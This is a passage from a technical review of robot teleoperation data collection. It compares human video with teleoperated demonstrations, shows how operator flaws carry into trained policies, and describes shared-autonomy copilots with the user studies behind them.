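| Half of each | 100 | 6.20 | 71.4% |

Human video gave nearly twice the success rate of teleoperation for about one person-hour of collection, but teleoperation was better when each source supplied 50 demonstrations per task.

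But the person-hours exclude the teleoperation used to train the models that convert the videos. Those models learned from 200 teleoperated recordings of these same four tasks, as well as from other robot videos. The 200 recordings alone took 5.26 person-hours, so human video saved no labour on the first four tasks. It saves labour when the same models convert videos of new tasks. At the measured rates, filming 50 demonstrations of each of the seven other tasks would take 1.6 person-hours, compared with 9.2 for teleoperating them. Conversion also uses computing time.

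FOMI allows a comparison with more similar equipment, because the same hand-held device can also control a robot. Three beginners made an average of 17.8 successful recordings per ten minutes without a robot and 8.4 by teleoperation. Policies trained on 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task succeeded in 70.5% of trials. With 25, 50 and 100 robot-free demonstrations per task, the success rates were 42.0%, 59.1% and 78.4%.

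At those rates, 25 teleoperated demonstrations take about 30 minutes, enough time for about 53 robot-free ones. Teleoperation therefore leads by roughly 11 percentage points for equal recording time, though with 88 trials per condition the true difference could be much smaller. If teleoperation also requires an assistant, as it did for Lee and colleagues, the 25 demonstrations cost an hour of labour. One person could make about 107 robot-free recordings in that time, and the advantage switches to robot-free recording. The comparison thus depends heavily on whether one person can run the robot alone. (The times exclude resetting the objects and recovering from failures.)

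In other experiments, the value of human data varied widely with the method of conversion. *TouchBridge* (2026) reports 72.5% success with 60 human-derived demonstrations per task and 77.5% with 60 teleoperated ones, which took seven times as long to collect. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), 100 human demonstrations alone gave 8.3% success, and 20 robot demonstrations alone gave 48.3%. Combining them gave 80.0%, close to the 81.7% from 60 robot demonstrations without human data.

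### How far the industry has moved

Companies are building large collections of human data, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Simple AI says it has collected more than 20,000 hours with its hand-held system, and has released 2,000 of them. Dyna Robotics, which Lee and colleagues list among the developers that train on human video, cited one million hours in the title of a 2026 technical report. BitRobot publishes both teleoperated humanoid data and recordings of furniture assembly.

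According to *HiFi-UMI*, developers still mostly use robot-free data for pre-training, the broad first stage of training, and teleoperated data for the final stage on a particular robot. Simple AI tested whether hand-held data could replace teleoperation in that final stage. For each of four tasks, it used 3,200 hand-held demonstrations, or 10 to 20 hours, and about 300 teleoperated ones, or 3 to 7 hours. Across three types of policy, the average success rates with the two kinds of data differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. The policies trained on hand-held data had far more demonstrations, but none came from the test room, where operators had recorded all the teleoperated ones.

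Recording people directly has not replaced teleoperation. The Maniformer team's records alone contain about ten times as many hours as Simple AI reports for its hand-held system, and China is still building training bases full of robots. But hours are a poor way to compare the two methods, because a person working directly can fit more repetitions into an hour than an operator working through a robot.

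## What trained policies inherit from flawed demonstrations

To find out which flaws carry over to the robot, researchers train policies on sets of demonstrations that differ in one respect, then test each policy on the same task. They usually put the same number of demonstrations in each set, so that a policy doesn't do worse just because a slow interface produced fewer of them.

An early study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), compared policies trained on demonstrations from operators of different skill. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators teleoperated simulated robots, each recording 50 demonstrations per task. In one task the robot moved a drink can to a bin, and in a harder one it fitted a square nut over a rod. The team trained policies on the 100 demonstrations from each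 pair of operators. Some policies received only the current state, while others also had a memory of earlier events.

| Operators | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |

Memory probably helps because people's actions depend on what they have just done. An operator who has missed a grasp may back away from the can, even though the scene looks the same as it did during the approach. Policies with memory learned almost as well from bad operators as from good ones on the can, but not on the nut.

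Inexperienced operators' recordings can help one policy and harm another. Adding them to the experienced operators' recordings of the nut task lowered success from 58.7% to 46.7% for the policy without memory but raised it from 66.0% to 73.3% for the policy with memory. (A separate set of 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator gave 84.0% with memory.) This comparison can't show which flaws caused the harm, because inexperienced operators tend to be slow, unsteady and inconsistent all at once.

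### Detours and jitter

The Maniformer team varied the flaws more directly in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. In its detour experiment, a robot picked up and placed a block with its right arm, then did the same with its left. The team fine-tuned π0.5 into four policies, each on 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. In ordinary data collection, delay, clutching and awkward controls can cause such flaws. The flawed demonstrations had 33% longer wrist paths than the clean ones and 1.8 times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They also averaged 1.6 pauses longer than 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 in the clean ones.

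| Share of flawed demonstrations | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path, demonstrations | 0.83 m | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 1.04 m |
| Wrist path, policy | 0.94 m | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 1.13 m |
| Joint jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk, policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Speed mismatch between chunks, policy | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
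| Time to finish, policy | 25.3 s | 28.6 s | 29.5 s | 32.6 s |

Between the first column and the last, the demonstrations' average path grew by 0.215 m and the policy's by 0.194 m. The share that the policy kept is

$$\frac{0.194}{0.215} \approx 90\%, \qquad \text{and for jerk} \qquad \frac{4.21 - 3.23}{5.46 - 3.29} \approx 45\%$$

These shares describe only the added flaws. Even the policy trained on clean demonstrations took a path 13% longer than the demonstrated one, so some of its inefficiency came from imperfect learning rather than from the operators.

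A policy can smooth out jitter because the jitter differs between recordings of nearly the same situation and partly cancels out. A 10 cm detour doesn't cancel out this way, because it takes the gripper to positions that appear only in demonstrations with a detour. The policy has nothing else to copy there.

The policy must still enter the detour. The measured path grew longer with each increase in the share of demonstrations that contained detours. A policy that always took the most common route would ignore detours until they appeared in about half of the demonstrations. The growth is expected from π0.5, which tends to produce each kind of motion about as often as it occurred in training.

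The pauses changed form. The number of slowdowns longer than 0.3 seconds had no consistent relation to the share of flawed demonstrations, but speed peaks per metre of path rose from 10.8 to 19.1, and the count of direction reversals from 3.2 to 10.0. The robot also changed speed more abruptly when one action chunk ended and the next began. The table gives this mismatch as

$$\frac{|v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}|}{|v_{\text{old}}|}$$

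where $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ are the velocities on either side of the boundary. With 20% flawed demonstrations, the mismatch had already risen by more than half, while jerk had hardly changed. An engineer who checked only for smoothness would have missed the problem. The team suspects that pauses teach the policy both to move and to wait in the same situation, so that consecutive chunks disagree, but it hasn't tested this explanation.

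The policy's path became about 20% longer, and its time increased by 29%. The wrist moved at about the same speed as before, so some of the extra time must have been spent waiting. Running the robot faster could reduce the time, but the robot would still take the longer route.

The 90% figure comes from one task and one model, so it may not hold elsewhere. Each flawed demonstration also combined pauses with detours, so the experiment can't show how much time the pauses and the detours each added. The steady increase in path length across four policies is better evidence than a comparison of any two.

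### Missing cues and faulty sensors

A longer movement can be useful. In Maniformer's experiment with a block outside the robot's initial view, one policy learned from demonstrations in which operators made the robot lean over and look before reaching. In 30 trials per policy, it chose the nearer arm every time, while the two policies trained on direct reaches did so 50% and 53% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from 53% to 100% is 27 to 64 percentage points.

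Collecting more direct reaches would not have closed this gap. Suppose that the block is on the left half of the time and on the right half of the time, and the policy's first image is the same in both cases. If the policy reaches left with probability $p$, its chance of choosing correctly is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. Another thousand demonstrations would only help the policy estimate $p$ more precisely, and a larger model would face the same sum. If the block were on the right 80% of the time, a policy that always reached right would be correct in 80% of trials. It would look skilled until someone moved the block.

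Looking first works only if the policy still has the information from the look when it chooses an arm. If the robot turns away from the block before reaching, the policy needs earlier images as well as the current one. The look also didn't clearly improve the movements that followed. The policy trained with the look completed the whole task in 60% of trials, compared with 33% and 40% for the two trained on direct reaches. If every trial with the wrong arm failed, the success rates with the correct arm were 60% with the look and 67% and 75% without it, so the gain came from choosing the correct arm more often.

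A recording can mislead a policy even when the operator does everything right. A robot's joint sensor measures angles from a zero position, so if that zero is 4 degrees off, every reading is too. The Maniformer study added fixed errors of this kind to recordings of a robot passing a test tube from its left hand to its right and inserting it into a rack. Each policy was again trained on 100 demonstrations, and the study measured success in the handover and insertion.

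| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| All correct | 63.3% |
| 25 correct, 75 with errors | 66.7% |
| All with errors, mostly in one direction | 26.7% |
| All with errors that averaged zero | 20.0% |

Correct joint angles in a quarter of the recordings were enough to prevent any visible loss in performance. One reason is that the policies predicted changes in joint angle. If a joint moves from 30 to 35 degrees, a sensor that reads 4 degrees too high records 34 to 39, but the change is still 5 degrees. The error does affect the angles the policy receives as input, but the team thinks the policy learned to rely more on its cameras. In a test where one robot collected the data and another with different zero positions ran the policy, all 30 trials failed.

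The team created the errors in the training data by adding a fixed offset to each batch of recordings. Real calibration faults may drift or occur together with other faults, so other collections may need more than the 25% of correct data that was enough here.

### Policies trained through different interfaces

Zhou's comparison of a VR controller and a SpaceMouse measured only how well operators performed. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) also trained policies on people's demonstrations with these devices. They added a third method, kinesthetic teaching, in which a person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand.

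One demonstrator, new to all three methods, practised each equally and then recorded 100 demonstrations per method for each task. The three tasks were opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle. To keep conditions similar across methods, the demonstrator switched methods after every ten recordings and marked the objects' starting positions. Each policy then had 20 test trials, half of them in situations outside the range of the training data.

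Kinesthetic teaching gave the best policies for the drawer and the glass. Its lead on the drawer was large, and its policy for the glass succeeded in 70% of trials. It did poorly on the pump. When a person moves the arm by hand, the robot records positions but no commands, so it has to replay the movement to produce commands for training. On the pump, the replay followed the right path but didn't press hard enough. The team had the robot replay the movement again, correcting for the error in the first replay. The second replay operated the pump, but its commands were jerky.

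For the drawer and glass tasks, the team also trained policies on a mix of kinesthetic and VR recordings. The best mixed policies outperformed the single-method ones by 20% on average. On the glass task, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success, only one more success in 20 trials than kinesthetic teaching alone, so most of the average gain must have come from the drawer. Mixing could still make collection easier, because it needs fewer kinesthetic demonstrations. In a study with 12 users, most preferred guiding the arm by hand for a single task but teleoperation for large-scale collection. Kinesthetic teaching was more physically tiring, and replaying each movement takes extra time.

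Two teleoperation devices can also differ in how well policies trained on their data perform. In *PRISM*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 demonstrations of each of three industrial tasks with a VR interface and another 200 with an exoskeleton. They trained three types of policy and tested each 20 times per task. ACT is the chunk-predicting policy that Zhao and colleagues introduced with ALOHA, diffusion policy turns random noise into actions over several steps, and π0 is a predecessor of π0.5. The table gives success with VR data first, then exoskeleton data.

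| Policy | Plugging and unplugging a component | Packing a caliper | Sorting from a conveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5% / 10% | 20% / 45% | 10% / 25% |
| Diffusion policy | 0% / 5% | 15% / 50% | 20% / 25% |
| π0 | 5% / 20% | 35% / 80% | 40% / 75% |

The exoskeleton was ahead in all nine comparisons, though in some by only a single trial. Yu and colleagues attribute its lead to the VR operators seeing mostly flat images with weak depth cues, and to the exoskeleton's joints matching the robot's more closely. The wider dataset includes VR rigs on two robots, only one of which is the model used for testing. If the VR demonstrations came from the other robot, part of the gap would come from the change of robot.

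No device is best for every policy, however. Hechtl, Blei and colleagues (2026), in *Wrench-ACT*, compared a VR controller with a pair of robot arms that transmitted force in both directions. With the paired arms, the operator pushed on a leader, the follower applied the same force, and the leader moved as the follower did. The team trained some policies to output positions and others to output forces. They recorded 200 to 300 demonstrations per task with each device for five contact tasks, such as inserting a peg and writing with a pen, and gave each policy 50 trials per task. The average success rates were:

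| Interface | Policy outputs forces | Policy outputs positions |
|---|---|---|
| Paired arms with force feedback | 76.8% | 34.8% |
| VR controller | 28.8% | 40.0% |

Operators with a VR controller choose positions, and the recorded forces are by-products of the robot's attempts to reach them, so a policy that copies those forces copies something the operator never chose. Calculation errors may also have contributed to the low figures for the mismatched pairs, since the team had to calculate forces from the VR recordings and positions from the paired-arm recordings.

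The two well-matched policies could both draw a line with the pen on paper lying on a box. The force policy succeeded in 84% of trials and the position policy in 78%. When the team raised the box by 2.5 cm, the force policy still succeeded in 76% of trials, but the position policy's success rate fell to 24%. The position policy had apparently learned the height of the paper more than how hard to press.

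The two devices differed in both the commands they recorded and what operators could feel. *HapticWorld* (2026) tested the effect of touch alone. Operators controlled a robot in a simulator learned from recordings of a real robot, either with or without feeling the torque the simulator predicted. Policies trained on their demonstrations then ran on a real robot. When operators had felt the torque, the policies opened a microwave in 19 of 20 trials, wiped a whiteboard in 19 and flipped a box in 16. When they hadn't, the counts were 14, 5 and 6. In most user studies, touch has a much smaller effect on operators' own success. Touch may also matter less on a physical robot, because a physical table stops an operator from pushing further. In the learned simulator, operators could push into situations that the real recordings didn't cover, where its predictions became unreliable.

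What operators see can change what a policy learns, even when the controls stay the same. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 novices to put a mug in a box with a simulated five-fingered hand. Some saw the hand's real shape. Others saw only 11 dots marking its joints and fingertips, with either all the dots coloured or only those on the thumb and index finger. Four experts also did the task and saw the real shape.

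The team trained two types of policy on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One received a point cloud of the scene and the hand's joint angles, and the other received the positions of the 11 dots and of two points on the mug. The last two columns give the share of trials in which the policy finished within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

| Operators and view | Successful demonstrations | Policy with point cloud | Policy with dots |
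|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real shape | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all dots coloured | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index coloured | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, real shape | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Novices who saw the coloured thumb and index finger made the most successful demonstrations. With equal numbers of demonstrations, though, their recordings produced the worst of the novice-trained policies when the input was the point cloud, and narrowly the best when it was the dots. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose the operator's display and the policy's inputs together. Experts' recordings produced better policies with either input, so a demonstration's value depends on more than whether it succeeded.

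The team repeated the training five times, drawing a different set of 100 demonstrations each time. For the group with all dots coloured, switching the policy's input changed the success rate by between −23.3 and +20.0 percentage points, depending on the draw. A single training run could therefore have shown a large gain or a large loss. Some of Maniformer's experiments used only one training run, which is a good reason to trust their large effects more than their small ones.

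### Scoring demonstrations before training

Training a policy is a slow way to discover that its demonstrations were poor, so researchers look for measures they can compute from the recordings. One measure is how consistently people act in similar situations. Li and colleagues calculated it for their three recording methods as

$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \left\| a - \bar{a}_K(s) \right\|^2$$

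where $D$ is the set of recorded states $s$ and actions $a$, and $\bar{a}_K(s)$ is the average action in the $K$ recorded states most similar to $s$. A low value means that the demonstrator did much the same thing whenever the robot was in much the same position. Kinesthetic teaching had lower values than teleoperation for the drawer and the glass, where it gave the best policies, and a high value for the pump, where it didn't.

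Consistency alone doesn't make demonstrations good, since an operator who takes the same detour every time is perfectly consistent. The recordings also need some variety so that the policy can learn what to do when the robot strays from the usual path. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, the novices with the coloured thumb and index finger were the most consistent of the three novice groups on four of five measures of movement, yet policies trained on their data ranked last when the input was a point cloud.

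A measure of whether the robot can follow a movement has a similar weakness. Takahashi and colleagues gave people feedback on this feasibility during peg insertion. Vibration alone led to the most feasible movements, but policies trained on those demonstrations succeeded less often than policies trained on demonstrations from people who saw a coloured path, with or without vibration.

Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, use several measures to advise operators after each recording. (A copilot can instead correct the commands during the recording, and *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports better policies from demonstrations made that way.) Their system gives each recording a score out of 10, based on how often the commands come near the ends of their range, how often the gripper opens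 and closes, how long the robot stalls, and how jerky its motion is. The jerk measure is

$$\log\left(\frac{T^3}{v_{\max}^2} \int_0^T \left\| \dddot{x}(t) \right\|^2 dt\right)$$

where $T$ is the duration, $v_{\max}$ the top speed and $\dddot{x}$ the jerk of the joints. The factor in front cancels the effect of overall speed, so an operator who makes the same movement at half the pace gets the same value. Meanwhile, a vision-language model compares camera images with an expert's demonstration to judge how far the task has progressed. A language model then turns the results into written advice, for example to grasp an object nearer its end so that the other hand has room to take it.

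The team first checked the system on 100 recordings, 28 of which were failures. The system flagged 24 of the failures and wrongly flagged 2 successes. Three novices then teleoperated a humanoid. On a task that involved passing an object between its hands, the operator who received advice after every attempt succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who received none. The advised operator averaged 51 seconds per attempt, compared with 45 and 72 for the others.

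Only one operator received advice on this task, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from personal skill. The operator with the lowest success rate did only this task, so may also have had less practice. The advised operator had the highest average score, 9.4, but the same system gave both the advice and the score. That system counts stillness as stalling, so it might also mark down an operator who stops to let the robot look for a hidden block. Narayanan and colleagues trained no policies on the recordings, and they leave for future work whether this kind of advice improves the trained robot.

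## How shared autonomy helps operators, and user studies of it

In shared autonomy, the robot's motion depends on both the operator's command and an automatic helper, called a copilot. The copilot acts while the operator is still moving, whereas advice given after an attempt leaves the operator to make the next one alone. Designs differ mainly in the information the copilot needs, which may be the exact path of the tool, a list of possible goals, examples of skilled motion, or only a definition of failure.

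### Virtual fixtures

The oldest design requires no learning. Rosenberg, in the 1992 paper on virtual fixtures, compared it to a ruler that guides a pencil. Software splits the operator's commanded velocity into a part along a chosen line, $v_\parallel$, and a part across it, $v_\perp$. It then sends the robot

$$v = v_\parallel + c\,v_\perp, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1$$

With $c = 0$ the tool moves as if on a rail, and with $c = 1$ the operator gets no help. Suppose an operator moves a peg towards a hole at 10 cm per second but aims 20 degrees off. After one second, the peg is 3.4 cm to one side of the line without help, and about 3 mm with $c = 0.1$. Other fixtures keep the tool out of a region, such as the space around a fragile part, by removing only the part of the command that would cross the boundary.

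The engineer has to know where the line belongs. If the software places the hole 5 mm too far to the left, a rigid rail makes the insertion impossible. With $c = 0.1$ the operator can still insert the peg, but has to command 5 cm of sideways movement to shift it by 5 mm.

### Inferring the goal and blending commands

If there are several possible targets, the copilot has to work out which one the operator wants. A common method gives each goal $g$ a probability and updates it after every command:

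$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

The last factor is the chance that an operator heading for $g$ would give command $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Suppose a robot faces two cups that are equally likely to be the target. If the operator's first movement is four times as likely when the target is the left cup as when it is the right, the probability that the left cup is the target rises to 80%. A second such movement raises it to 94%.

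The copilot then computes its own command $a_c$ and blends it with the operator's command $a_h$:

$$a = \alpha\,a_c + (1 - \alpha)\,a_h$$

The weight $\alpha$ often grows with the copilot's confidence. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace this formulation to a 2013 paper by Dragan and Srinivasa. They also describe an alternative by Javdani and colleagues, in which the copilot chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across all the goals. If both cups are on the far side of the table, such a copilot can help move the gripper forward before it has identified which cup the operator wants.

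Schaff and Walter point out in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) that a copilot often can't identify the goal until the operator is close to it, when there is less left to help with. A wrong guess can also be worse than no help. In a joystick study in *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026), one of the methods compared easily trapped the robot in a grasp the operator didn't want. The problem was worse when the software hadn't detected the grasp the operator wanted, and many trials ran out of time. The method's good completion times exclude these failed trials.

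### Pulling a command towards skilled motion

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, built a copilot that needs no list of goals. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from recorded actions. The copilot first adds $k$ steps of noise to the operator's command, out of a possible $K$:

$$\tilde{a} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_k}\;a_h + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_k}\;\epsilon$$

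Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_k$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. The network then uses the current state to help remove the noise in $k$ steps. Because it learned from skilled actions, it moves the command towards one a skilled operator might have given.

The ratio $k/K$ sets how much the copilot can change the operator's command. When $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is 0.81, the noisy command contains 90% of the original, and the result stays fairly close to it. When $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is 0.01, only 10% remains, so the network produces a skilled action that depends little on the operator's command and may lead to the wrong cup.

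The method works without a reward or a model of the operator, but it needs recordings of skilled behaviour, which a team that wants a copilot for collecting demonstrations may not have yet. It can also be slow, because the network runs once for every step of noise removal. *FlashBack* (Sun et al., 2025) reduced this to a single run. *Assistron* (2026) applies a related idea to an existing VLA, steering its flow-matching process towards the user's commands without retraining it.

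### Adding a small correction

Schaff and Walter's own copilot adds a correction $a_r$, called a residual, to the operator's command. They train it to make the smallest corrections that achieve a required level of performance:

$$a = a_h + a_r, \qquad \min \; \mathbb{E}\,\|a_r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad J \ge d$$

$J$ is the expected reward for behavior that matters whatever the goal, such as not crashing, and $d$ is its required minimum. If the copilot didn't have to keep its corrections small, it could avoid every collision by cancelling the operator's commands and staying still. Schaff and Walter trained a copilot solely to avoid crashes in a simulated spacecraft. The same copilot helped pilots land between two flags and fly to a target in mid-air, though it had no information about either goal.

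They used reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Training takes far more attempts than a person could sit through, so a simulated operator has to give the commands. Yoneda and colleagues warn that if the simulated operator behaves unlike real people, the copilot may not work with them.

### The Residual Copilot

Sha and colleagues addressed this problem in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, published in March 2026. Operators used a GELLO leader arm to control a seven-joint robot in three assembly tasks with less than 1 mm of clearance. They had to mesh a gear with its neighbours, insert a peg or thread a large nut onto a bolt. Fifteen times a second, the copilot adjusts the operator's target for the gripper:

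$$p = p_h + \delta p, \qquad q = \delta q \otimes q_h, \qquad u = u_h + \delta u$$

Here $p$ is the gripper's position, $q$ its orientation and $u$ its opening. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the copilot applies a small rotation $\delta q$ to the orientation the operator chose. The copilot receives no camera images, only 35 numbers that include the operator's command, the copilot's previous correction, and the gripper's position relative to the two parts that have to fit together.

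The simulated operator is a lookup table built from less than five minutes of real teleoperation. At each lookup, a program searches the recording for the commands closest to the current one, using the distance

$$d(a, a') = w_1\|p - p'\| + w_2\,d_{\text{rot}}(q, q') + w_3\,|u - u'|$$

where $d_{\text{rot}}$ is the angle between two orientations and the $w$'s are weights. The program picks one of the nearest matches at random, favouring closer ones, and replays the 5 to 15 commands that begin there. It also adds smooth random disturbances, so the copilot experiences a wider range of mistakes than the recording contains.

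During training, the copilot often pushes the robot into positions that the recording doesn't cover. A network trained to imitate the operator may produce commands there that no person would give, whereas the lookup table returns only commands that a person gave, to which the disturbances are then added.

The copilot practises with this simulated operator and receives a large reward for completing the task. It loses reward for dropping the part, pressing too hard, tilting the gripper, or making large or jerky corrections. To prepare it for the real robot, Sha and colleagues tuned the simulator until its movements matched real recordings, then varied the controller settings and added errors of about 2 mm to the positions of the parts. The copilot needed no further training on the real robot, where separate software estimates the parts' positions from a depth camera.

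### The user study

Twelve novices did the gear or peg task, and four experienced operators threaded the nut. Each person practiced for five minutes, then did one task, alternating between direct and assisted control. They made 10 attempts per method with the gear, 8 with the peg, and 5 with the nut.

Assistance raised success on all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading, and generally shortened completion times. Sha and colleagues also give side-by-side comparisons in which the same person used both methods. Success with the nut rose from 40% to 100%, and average time fell from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds with the gear and from 26.0 to 18.1 seconds with the peg. With five attempts per method, 40% is only two successes, so the nut comparison is best read as an illustration. Participants also reported greater satisfaction and lower workload on several parts of the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX),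 a standard questionnaire.

In the nut task, the copilot steadied the nut and amplified the operator's turns. With the gear, it completed the insertion and made the small rotations that line up the teeth. With the peg, it held the gripper centred above the part, and the operator decided when to grasp. Even with this help, operators using GELLO had to make the half-turn of the nut in three movements because the interface couldn't do it in one.

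Participants knew which method they were using, and their written instructions said that the copilot would correct small errors and finish insertions. This could have affected their ratings of workload and satisfaction, though it is less likely to explain the higher success rate. All sixteen participants were male students aged 20 to 30, and the nut results come from four of them.

Other user studies from 2026 found smaller or mixed benefits. In *SUBTA* (2026), a system for assembling blocks with two arms, completion rose from 55.6% to 75% with assistance, and operators reported lower mental workload. The paper presents the rise in completion as practically important rather than statistically significant. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), novices using a force-aware assistant for robot hands inserted a peg in 52% of attempts, compared with 64% for a simpler force-tracking method. The gap is only three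 insertions, with 25 attempts per method, but the results give no sign that the force-aware assistant improved on the simpler method in this task.

### When guidance makes a capable policy worse

Sha and colleagues also compared copilots in simulation, using several kinds of simulated operator, including an expert policy trained on 2,000 successful runs of the Residual Copilot. The table gives average progress over 1,000 trials, first with the lookup-table operator and then with the expert policy. For the gear and peg, progress measures how close the gripper came to its final pose, and for the nut, how much of the turn it completed.

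| Copilot | Lookup operator: gear / peg / nut | Expert policy: gear / peg / nut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 85% / 16% | 99% / 99% / 61% |
| Diffusion, trained on expert runs | 95% / 90% / 27% | 94% / 90% / 28% |
| Residual, trained with an imitation network as operator | 86% / 46% / 2% | 98% / 44% / 0% |
| Residual Copilot | 100% / 99% / 81% | 98% / 93% / 74% |

The diffusion copilot and the expert policy learned from the same runs. The expert policy alone made 61% progress on the nut. When any of the five simulated operators guided the diffusion copilot with commands, progress never exceeded 34%. The copilot helped the weak lookup operator a little, raising its progress from 16% to 27%, but this was still less than half of the expert policy's progress.

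Sha and colleagues explain that guidance can pull actions away from those that accomplish the task. To thread a nut, the robot has to keep turning about one axis while controlling the contact force. If the operator's command tilts the nut and the policy would hold it level, a compromise between them still tilts it, perhaps enough to lose the thread. Compromising does less harm in free space, where the robot has room to recover.

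This doesn't fully explain why progress also fell to 28% when the commands came from the expert policy. But two runs of the same skilled policy may differ in timing. If one is about to turn the nut while the other is about to let go, a mixture of their actions may do neither properly.

The Residual Copilot avoided most of this loss because it was trained to make corrections that lead to success when added to someone else's commands. It still lowered the expert policy's progress on the peg from 99% to 93%. Its results also depended on the operator, since it reached only 21% on the nut when an imitation network gave the commands. Real people may change how they move as they get used to a copilot, and training with a fixed recording can't prepare it for that.

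### Adjusting stiffness and leaving the path to the operator

A copilot can also leave the operator's commands unchanged and alter how firmly the robot follows them. *Stiffness Copilot* uses images from a camera on the robot's wrist to choose a separate stiffness for each direction. To make training labels, one of its developers recorded 16 simulated demonstrations per task, and software estimated how strongly the surroundings resisted in each direction. The label for direction $j$ follows

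$$k_{\text{robot},j} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{k_{\text{environment},j} + \varepsilon}$$

so the robot is soft where the surroundings are stiff, and stiff where they give way. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. On the real robot, software scales the result to between 300 and 3,000 newtons per metre. On a cabinet door, the arm is stiff along the direction of opening and soft towards the hinge, which limits the strain from an imprecise pull.

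Eighteen people, twelve of whom had teleoperated before, tried the copilot and two fixed stiffness settings, making three attempts at each task. An attempt failed if it took more than 60 seconds or triggered an emergency stop. Each cell gives the results for low stiffness, the copilot and high stiffness, in that order.

| Task | Success | Average peak force | Time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
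| Wiping a vase | 76% / 87% / 24% | 61 / 59 / 117 N | 31.0 / 25.3 / 33.6 s |
| Inserting a gear-shaped pin | 67% / 81% / 70% | 49 / 33 / 81 N | 35.4 / 24.2 / 22.0 s |
| Opening a cabinet door | 83% / 70% / 31% | 41 / 64 / 101 N | 24.9 / 15.1 / 18.6 s |

Average workload on the NASA-TLX, a 0-to-100 scale, was 39 with the copilot, 49 at low stiffness and 52 at high stiffness. The paper concludes that the copilot is about as safe as low stiffness and as quick as high stiffness. That conclusion fits the results for the vase and the pin well. On the door, low stiffness gave more successes and lower forces than the copilot, whose main advantage was speed. The study tested only the three tasks in the training data, so it doesn't show whether the copilot could choose a suitable stiffness for an unfamiliar door.

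### Steering a pretrained VLA

SAPS uses the general-purpose policy π0.5 as its copilot. When the operator isn't touching the controls, π0.5 moves the robot. When the operator gives a command, SAPS uses the blending formula above, with $a_c$ coming from π0.5. Zhou and colleagues tested three ways to set $\alpha$ during the operator's input. Under takeover it is 0, so the operator has full control of the movement. Under equal blending it is 0.5. The last rule uses the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

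$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

If the commands agree, $\alpha$ is 0.998 and π0.5 has almost full control. If they point in opposite directions, $\alpha$ is 0.002 and the operator has almost full control. If they are at right angles, each has equal weight. SAPS controls the gripper's opening separately, so that π0.5 doesn't immediately drop something the operator has just grasped.

Fourteen people used a gamepad to do two tasks in simulation, and thirteen of them did two more on a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. They didn't know which method was active. For the real arm, the results were:

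| Method | Success | Time when successful | Share of time under operator input | Workload, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 8.3% | 44.8 s | 0% | – |
| Teleoperation | 34.5% | 42.4 s | 100% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 37.8 s | 44% | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 64.3% | 34.4 s | 45% | 38.5 |
| Angle-based blending | 67.2% | 36.1 s | 43% | 41.2 |

Takeover gave the highest success rate on the real arm, so operators needed only a policy that could do parts of the task and an easy way to interrupt it, without a sophisticated mixture of commands. In simulation, equal blending and teleoperation both succeeded 44.0% of the time, while angle-based blending reached 75.0% and takeover 65.5%. One simulated task required a sustained movement opposite to the direction π0.5 chose, and with equal weights the operator's and the policy's commands largely cancelled out.

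Angle-based blending can still steer the robot into an obstacle, as can a policy that averages different operators' routes. If π0.5 steers 45 degrees to the left of the obstacle and the operator steers 45 degrees to the right, each command gets half the weight, and the blended command can point straight at the obstacle.

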